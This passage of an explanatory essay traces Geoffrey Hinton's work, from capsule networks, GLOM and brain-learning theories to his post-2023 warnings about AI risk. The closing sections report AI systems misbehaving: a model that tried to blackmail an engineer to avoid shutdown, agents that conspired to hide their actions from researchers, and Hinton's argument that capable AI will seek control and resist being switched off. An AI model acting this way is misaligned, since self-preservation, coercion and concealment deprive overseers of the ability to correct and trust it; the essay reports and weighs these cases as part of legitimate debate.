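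They then built a simpler network for comparison, using the capsule network's two convolutional layers followed by global average pooling and an output layer. It scored 94.1% on affNIST with 5.3 million weights, while the original capsule network scored 79% with 13.5 million. It also slightly outscored the 2018 version (93.1%) and the stacked autoencoders (92.2%). Removing the routing from the original capsule network raised its score to 81.8%. Making all the parts share the same matrices as well raised it to 93.2%, and Gu and colleagues point out that this sharing amounts to global average pooling.

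This result is awkward for Hinton, because a network that averages away position in its last step did best on the test that was supposed to show the advantage of keeping track of pose. But affNIST, like ImageNet, doesn't score networks on whether they keep track of pose.

Capsules did better on overlapping digits, where average pooling did badly because it mixes the two digits. Gu and colleagues beat them there only with a different convolutional network, which had large filters and no average pooling. It got 97.1% right, compared with 95.2% for the capsule network. They acknowledge that no single convolutional network beat capsules on every test. They also found that the redrawing task and the squashing function help a network represent properties such as slant separately, and that both work just as well in a convolutional network.

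### Are capsules harder to fool?

In a separate experiment, Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) tested Hinton's suggestion about altered images by comparing a capsule network with a ResNet on CIFAR-10, in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*. The two networks were about equally accurate on normal photographs. The table shows the share of photographs each still classified correctly after a strong attack. "Extra training" means the networks were also trained on altered images.

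| | ResNet, standard attack | Capsules, standard attack | Capsules, attack designed for capsules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0% | 17.3% | 4.8% |
| Extra training | 43.9% | 45.5% | 43.7% |

Capsules were harder to fool with methods developed for other networks, but most of that advantage disappeared once somebody developed a method for capsules. After extra training, the two kinds of network performed almost equally well. Gu and colleagues declined to call capsules more robust, because the capsule network had more weights and because better attacks might lower its score further. In 2014 Hinton cautiously predicted that capsules might not be fooled as easily. The 4.8% supports that prediction only in the narrowest sense and amounts to very little protection.

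### Why capsules did not scale

Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues wrote in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023) that the best ImageNet accuracy they could find for any capsule network was 60.07%, from a 2019 design. The best convolutional networks and transformers, which were later and much larger, had reached about 90%. Krizhevsky's 2012 network, which used max-pooling, had already reached nearly the same accuracy as the capsule network, at 59.3%.

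Mitterreiter and colleagues wanted to know why. In theory, the active capsules and their connections form a different tree for each image, with a face at the top, for example, and the eyes and mouth below it. The researchers trained 121 capsule networks of various shapes and looked for these trees.

One set of networks had five layers, with 16 capsules in each of the first four and ten in the last. They measured how much each capsule's routing weights varied from image to image, and converted this into the number of targets the capsule effectively used. They also counted "dead" capsules, whose output stayed close to zero whatever the image. These are the averages over ten training runs:

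| Layer | Dead capsules (of 16) | Live capsules in the next layer | Targets effectively used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 14.9 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 10.1 | 10 | 3.8 |

In the middle layers, a capsule sent its output to nearly the same place every time. Only the last step varied much, and there the network learned from the labels what to distinguish. In the first layer, all 16 capsules were active for every image, so they can't have stood for parts that some digits have and others lack. The lengths of the capsules' outputs also changed when the digit was rotated or stretched, although they were supposed to stay constant.

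The dead capsules have a mathematical explanation. During training, the correction to a capsule's matrix is proportional to the capsule's output, and the correction to its output is proportional to the matrix:

∂L/∂W(ij) = ∂L/∂û(j|i) · u(i), and ∂L/∂u(i) = Σⱼ ∂L/∂û(j|i) · W(ij),

where *L* is the error that training tries to reduce. When both are close to zero, both corrections are too, and the capsule never recovers. In layer 4 this happened to 63% of the capsules, and in other experiments to as many as 84%. Adding layers made it worse. Networks that skipped the routing and gave every connection the same fixed weight were more accurate, probably because they kept all of their capsules in use.

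Routing also uses a lot of memory. For *n* capsules of *d* numbers each, it needs memory proportional to n²d², because every pair of part and whole has its own matrix. The attention step in a transformer needs memory proportional to d².

This is strong evidence against the 2017 design, and it probably applies to the many later versions that divide up weights in the same way. It is weaker evidence against capsules in general because, as Mitterreiter and colleagues admit, nobody has defined a capsule precisely enough to test them all.

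### GLOM and after

Hinton himself had given up on routing by then. In *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, Hinton (2021) wrote that capsules had "not scaled well to larger datasets" and, unlike transformers, were not among the ideas that "just want to work". He thought their basic weakness was that each capsule was reserved for one type of part. A designer has to decide whether an eye and a car headlight are the same type. If one capsule handles both, it can't predict whether the whole is a face or a car. If they have separate capsules, the network can't use what it learns about one for the other, although eyes and headlights are arranged in much the same way.

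His new proposal, GLOM, gives every location in the image its own stack of vectors, one for each level. At the tip of a nose, the stack might represent a nostril, a nose, a face and a person. The network repeatedly replaces each vector with a weighted average of its previous value, predictions from the levels above and below, and the vectors at the same level in nearby locations, with similar ones counting for more. After enough rounds, all the locations on the face should have the same face-level vector. At the level below, locations on the nose should share one vector and locations on the mouth another. These "islands" of identical vectors form the tree. GLOM doesn't need routing because every location already has a vector for every level.

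The paper's first sentence states that it "does not describe a working system". *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts* (2022) tried a small variant on shapes made of ellipses, a toy problem that Hinton had used in his 2013 lecture. Five years after the proposal, Modi and Rawat (2026), in *Modern GLOM*, still call a working implementation "elusive". Their earlier attempt learned by copying a large vision model that others had trained. Without that model, its internal vectors collapsed into one another, and it failed completely at dividing images into regions. Training it from scratch took almost a day even on CIFAR-10. They report that a new version can represent parts and wholes and learn from a single training example, but they leave the measurements for a later paper.

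Modi and Rawat describe the field as split between people who build geometry into networks and people who expect scale to make that unnecessary. They think a network needs both geometry and scale. They concede that training a transformer on enough data usually hides the problems that capsules were meant to solve, which plausibly explains why so few people have felt the need for capsules.

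## The brain, the future of AI and the 2023 change of mind

With capsules, Hinton was trying to make neural networks more like the brain. In the AMA he also argued that if a learning method works this well in a computer, the brain may use something like it.

### Does the brain use backpropagation?

KDnuggets quotes Hinton as saying that he now saw "a small chance" that the cortex does backpropagation through several layers. He told Mitchell that in the 1980s he considered the algorithm "a silly idea" compared with Boltzmann machines, even for use in computers. He withdrew as a co-author of Rumelhart and James McClelland's books on neural networks just before publication because backpropagation was their main subject, a decision he now calls a mistake.

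He was more confident in the weaker claim that the brain learns by gradient descent. Backpropagation is a very fast way to find the direction in which to change each connection, but it is not the only way. A slow way is to change one connection slightly and see whether the error rises or falls, so a network with a million connections needs a million trials for one step. A brain could follow the gradient without backpropagation if it had another reasonably quick way to estimate it.

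Michael Jordan had told Gomes a month earlier that "we don't know how neurons learn", and he wasn't sure that small changes in synapse strength were responsible. He thought it "pretty clear" that the brain does not send a signal back through its layers to adjust everything. Deep networks also had no spikes, the brief pulses nerve cells use to signal, and no dendrites, the branches that receive them. He saw backpropagation as a productive step away from realism about neurons.

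Hinton indirectly answered the point about spikes by discussing newer models that did imitate them. On the main point, he and Jordan were closer than their tone suggests. Hinton also thought that we were probably a long way from understanding how the brain learns, and "a small chance" is compatible with "pretty clear it doesn't". They disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hinton thought that the success of deep learning made his theory of the brain more credible. It does remove one reason for doubt, because it shows that many small adjustments can produce many layers of useful features. But it can't show that the brain gets its features that way, so Jordan's caution seems right here.

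According to KDnuggets, Hinton also said that the brain recognizes objects and understands sentences with "surprisingly little serial depth", meaning few sequential steps, and that artificial networks should do the same. The field instead moved toward deeper networks. ResNet50, which Azulay and Weiss tested, is named for its 50 layers.

### An answer from 2020, and Hinton's doubts about it

Neuroscientists had a specific objection to backpropagation in the brain. Each unit in an artificial network has an activity, which it passes forward, and during training it also gets an error signal, which can be positive or negative. A nerve cell has only its rate of firing, which can't go below zero. *Backpropagation and the Brain*, a 2020 paper by Timothy Lillicrap, Hinton and others, revived an old answer to this. Hinton explained it that year to Craig Smith, in *Geoffrey Hinton Discusses His Latest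 Research and the Future of AI*: the cell could represent the error by how fast its activity is changing. Activity can go up or down, so both signs are available. With *x* for the activity of the sending cell and *y* for that of the receiving cell, the connection between them changes in proportion to

x · dy/dt.

Suppose *x* is 0.5, and feedback from higher areas pushes *y* up from 0.6 to 0.8. The product is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the connection gets stronger. If the feedback pushes *y* down to 0.5 instead, the product is −0.05 and the connection gets weaker.

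Biologists have found something similar in real synapses, which tend to strengthen when the receiving cell fires just after the sending cell and to weaken when it fires just before. If the receiving cell is speeding up, more of its spikes come after an incoming spike than before it, so the timing rule and the formula agree. Hinton told Smith that he and McClelland had suggested in 1987, before anyone had discovered the timing rule, using such differences in activity.

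This answers Jordan's claim that the brain clearly does nothing of the kind, but it shows only that the brain could. Hinton himself was "still somewhat skeptical". He had come to think backpropagation "too good an algorithm for the brain" because it is good at packing a lot of knowledge into few connections. The networks of the time had perhaps a billion connections, about as many as a cubic millimetre of brain, and were trained on enormous amounts of data. A person has trillions of connections and lives for one or two billion seconds. The brain therefore has too little experience for its number of connections, and may need a different algorithm. In the AMA, he had used nearly the same arithmetic to argue that most learning must happen without a teacher.

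He called his alternative back relaxation. Higher layers predict what lower layers should contain, and each layer learns to agree with the prediction for the same image and to disagree with predictions for other images. Information about errors moves down only one layer each time the network sees the image, rather than through the whole network at once. He was very excited about it until he found that his simpler 2006 method, which trains one layer at a time from the bottom up, worked just as well. He admitted to Smith that he hadn't done the controls carefully enough.

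In December 2025 Hinton told Hejuan Zhao, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (2025), that his mission in life had always been to understand how the brain learns. "I sort of failed at that," he said, and described the technology as a side effect of the attempt.

### How the forecasts turned out

Hinton's deadline for a program that could watch a YouTube video and tell the story of what happened was about November 2019. He was probably right about the direction but several years too early, though that depends on what counts as a story. Programs of the time could caption short clips, but programs that could follow an arbitrary video and recount it came later, with the chatbots of the 2020s that accept pictures and sound. When Smith raised the subject of video in 2020, Hinton talked about training networks to judge whether two frames came from the same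 video, which is a good way to learn useful features but falls far short of telling a story.

He made the same kind of mistake about medicine. In 2016 he predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years. In a public interview in July 2025, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he said he had been wrong by about a factor of three, partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical professions are. Taken literally, this also revises his forecast to 2031.

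Hinton gave no date for when deep learning would be able to reason, but according to KDnuggets, DeepMind's Neural Turing Machine had convinced him for the first time that it would be capable of "real reasoning in the not too distant future". The network learned to read from and write to a separate memory, and had learned a sorting procedure from examples.

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Apple, argued that the reasoning models of the day had basic limits because they failed once logic puzzles became hard enough. Hinton replied in the Digital Watch interview that people also give up on problems far too hard for them, and nobody concludes that they can't reason at all. He had the better argument, and results soon made the dispute look dated. In *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes Hinton's delight when an AI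 solved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems using a branch of mathematics nobody had thought to apply to it. That was less than twelve years after the AMA, so "not too distant" seems fair.

At the Sana AI Summit in New York, Lichtenberg reports, Hinton also told Joel Hellermark, the head of Sana AI, why he expected more. A program that plays Go can improve without human games by playing against itself. A language model could do something similar by reasoning from its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another of its beliefs. The model can find such a contradiction without new data, and the contradiction shows that something needs correcting.

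Hinton's remaining guess was that the long-term future of machine learning would be something most researchers in 2014 found "utterly ridiculous" and would reject as a paper for NIPS, the field's leading conference. The outcome fits this rather well, since few people in 2014 expected that training a network to predict the next word would produce a program that could discuss almost anything. Hinton told Zhao that he too was surprised by how far language alone had got. But the method fits badly, because the advances so far have come mostly from ideas that reviewers accepted. The paper that introduced the transformer appeared at NIPS itself in 2017, and transformers learn by backpropagation.

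### What changed in 2023

The KDnuggets articles contain no warning from Hinton about the dangers of AI, although the subject may still have come up. In May 2023 such warnings became his main occupation. In *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, Hamilton (2023) quotes him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people.

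Hinton left Google at the same time. Hamilton reports that he resigned specifically to speak about the risks, but Hinton told Zhao that he had always planned to retire at 75 and had timed his departure so that he could speak freely to the *New York Times* on 1 May.

Hinton gave up the assumption behind much of his career. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, which quotes his interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he says he "had always believed" that making AI work more like the brain would make it smarter, but then realized that digital networks already had something much better than anything in a brain. The University of Toronto's report of a talk he gave later in 2023 attributes the change to the rapid progress of language models and to how easily digital networks can be copied and can share what they learn.

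Language models impressed Hinton because they knew so much with so few connections. According to Hamilton's article, the technology behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a brain, yet GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. Taken literally, these figures mean that GPT-4 had more than 10,000 times as much knowledge per connection as a person. Hinton suggested that the networks might have a much better learning algorithm than people do.

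He had made almost the same observation to Smith in 2020. At the time, he took backpropagation's ability to fit knowledge into few connections as a reason to think that the brain doesn't use it, but by 2023 he took it as a reason to think that the brain's method is inferior. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because GPT-4 had also read far more than anyone could in a lifetime, and a person who had read that much might also know a great deal.

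### A trillion bits against a hundred

His argument about copying is stronger. In the abstract of his lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) describes learning that relies on the quirks of one particular piece of hardware as "mortal". The knowledge works only in that hardware and dies with it. A newer machine can acquire it by learning to imitate the older one's outputs, but this is slow. A teacher and a pupil are in roughly the same position. No two brains are wired alike, so the teacher can't hand over connection strengths and has to use words and examples.

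Digital networks can run the same weights on thousands of machines. Each copy reads different data and works out how it would like to change its weights, and then all of them adopt the average. If there are *K* copies and copy *k* wants to change a weight *w* by Δₖ, the update is

w ← w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K) / K.

Suppose three copies share a weight of 0.50 and calculate changes to it of +0.06, 0 and −0.03. The average is +0.01, so all three set the weight to 0.51. The copies do this for every weight, so each benefits from data that only the others have seen.

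Hinton puts numbers on the difference. According to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" each time, or about one bit per connection. *Hinton: language as a modelling medium and mortal computation*, a set of notes on one of his lectures, gives about 100 bits for a spoken sentence. One exchange between copies is thus worth

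10¹² / 10² = 10¹⁰

sentences, or ten billion. Somebody who spoke one sentence every five seconds, day and night, would need about 1,600 years to get through them.

This compares how much the two channels can carry, not how much anyone learns. Many of the trillion bits are redundant because copies that read similar text produce similar weight changes. A listener can interpret a sentence using everything they already know, so "The bridge is down" takes very few bits but can change a whole day's plans. Writing also lets one sentence reach millions of readers. Averaging works only among copies of the same network. Models from two different companies have different weights, so they can learn from each other only by imitation, much as people do.

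Even if only one bit in a million were useful, an exchange would still convey as much as 10,000 sentences. Engineers had been dividing training data among copies of a network for years before 2023, but by then Hinton had come to see the technique as an advantage over biology rather than a convenience for engineers.

### The argument for danger, and a reply

A better form of intelligence need not be a threat, so Hinton needs a further argument. He gave it at a conference in May 2023, which Brown describes in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, and he has repeated it since. An AI that acts in the world has to set itself subgoals, just as someone travelling from Switzerland to North America first has to get to an airport, an example Hinton uses in his Digital Watch interview. More control helps with almost any goal, so a capable system will tend to seek it.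 It will also try to avoid being switched off, because it can't finish its task once it's off. No one has to build in malice or a will to live for this to happen. A system much smarter than the people supervising it can also persuade them to do what it can't do directly.

Hinton doesn't think greater intelligence always makes matters worse. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports an example in which someone asks an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world. However, a system can understand what people want without caring about it, and Hinton thinks present systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal they have.

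Yann LeCun has given the most serious reply, which Nicholas Thompson put to Hinton in the July 2025 interview in Digital Watch. LeCun had told Thompson the day before that language models can't become powerful enough to be a great danger, because they learn mostly from text, have no proper model of the world and can't plan. He also argued that they are unlikely to turn against people, because somebody would have to design the bad intention into them.

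Hinton answered that the models were improving on all those weaknesses. As for intentions, he pointed to a language model that had tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to turn it off, although nobody had trained it to do so. A more alarming example came in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents carried out a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Ma, Hinton noted that the agents were told to work out how to exploit a software flaw, but that they also learned to collaborate and conspired to hide their actions from the researchers.

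That counts heavily against the second part of LeCun's reply, since nobody had to design the deception into the systems. The first part has also become less convincing as the systems have improved. Still, deceiving researchers during an assigned task is much less than seeking control over people in general. Hinton's argument gives a reason to expect systems to go from one to the other, but it doesn't show how likely that is or whether training could prevent it.

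### His position in 2026

The probabilities Hinton gives vary. In July 2025 he accepted a figure of about 20% for a catastrophe within 20 years, but added that such numbers are "all just gut feelings". Lichtenberg reported in June 2026 that Hinton put the chance of human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected in September that this estimate was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would get on a bus that had a 10% chance of crashing.

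Eight days after that reply came out, Alpañés (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, quoted him in the headline as saying that he was not a doomer and saw a 1% chance that AI "will destroy us". The figures may refer to different periods or outcomes, but a tenfold difference supports Huang's point about the number. It weakens Hinton's point about the bus less, since few people would board a bus with a 1% chance of crashing either. In November he avoided numbers and told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was "a significant chance" of extinction but that people could still do a lot to prevent it.

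His demands have become more urgent. After a closed briefing for US senators in September, he said Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures. He wants independent evaluators to test models the way the Food and Drug Administration checks medicines. In October he and Yoshua Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack and to keep a record of failures. In September, Ma reports, he said regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. Two months later Kennedy placed him firmly among those who want to slow AI down quickly.

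In the longer term, Hinton hopes to make AI care about people. He told Zhao that a baby and its mother were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, and that AI should have something like maternal instincts. He argued that a system that truly cared would not want to remove that care, even if it could rewrite its own code. He was taking biology as his model for safety, although he had given up on the brain as the best model for intelligence. This approach is difficult because evolution developed maternal care over millions of years, and companies are racing to build something else. His practical advice has been to choose training texts carefully. Lichtenberg reports that at the Sana AI Summit, Hinton compared careless choices to teaching a child to read from the diaries of serial killers.
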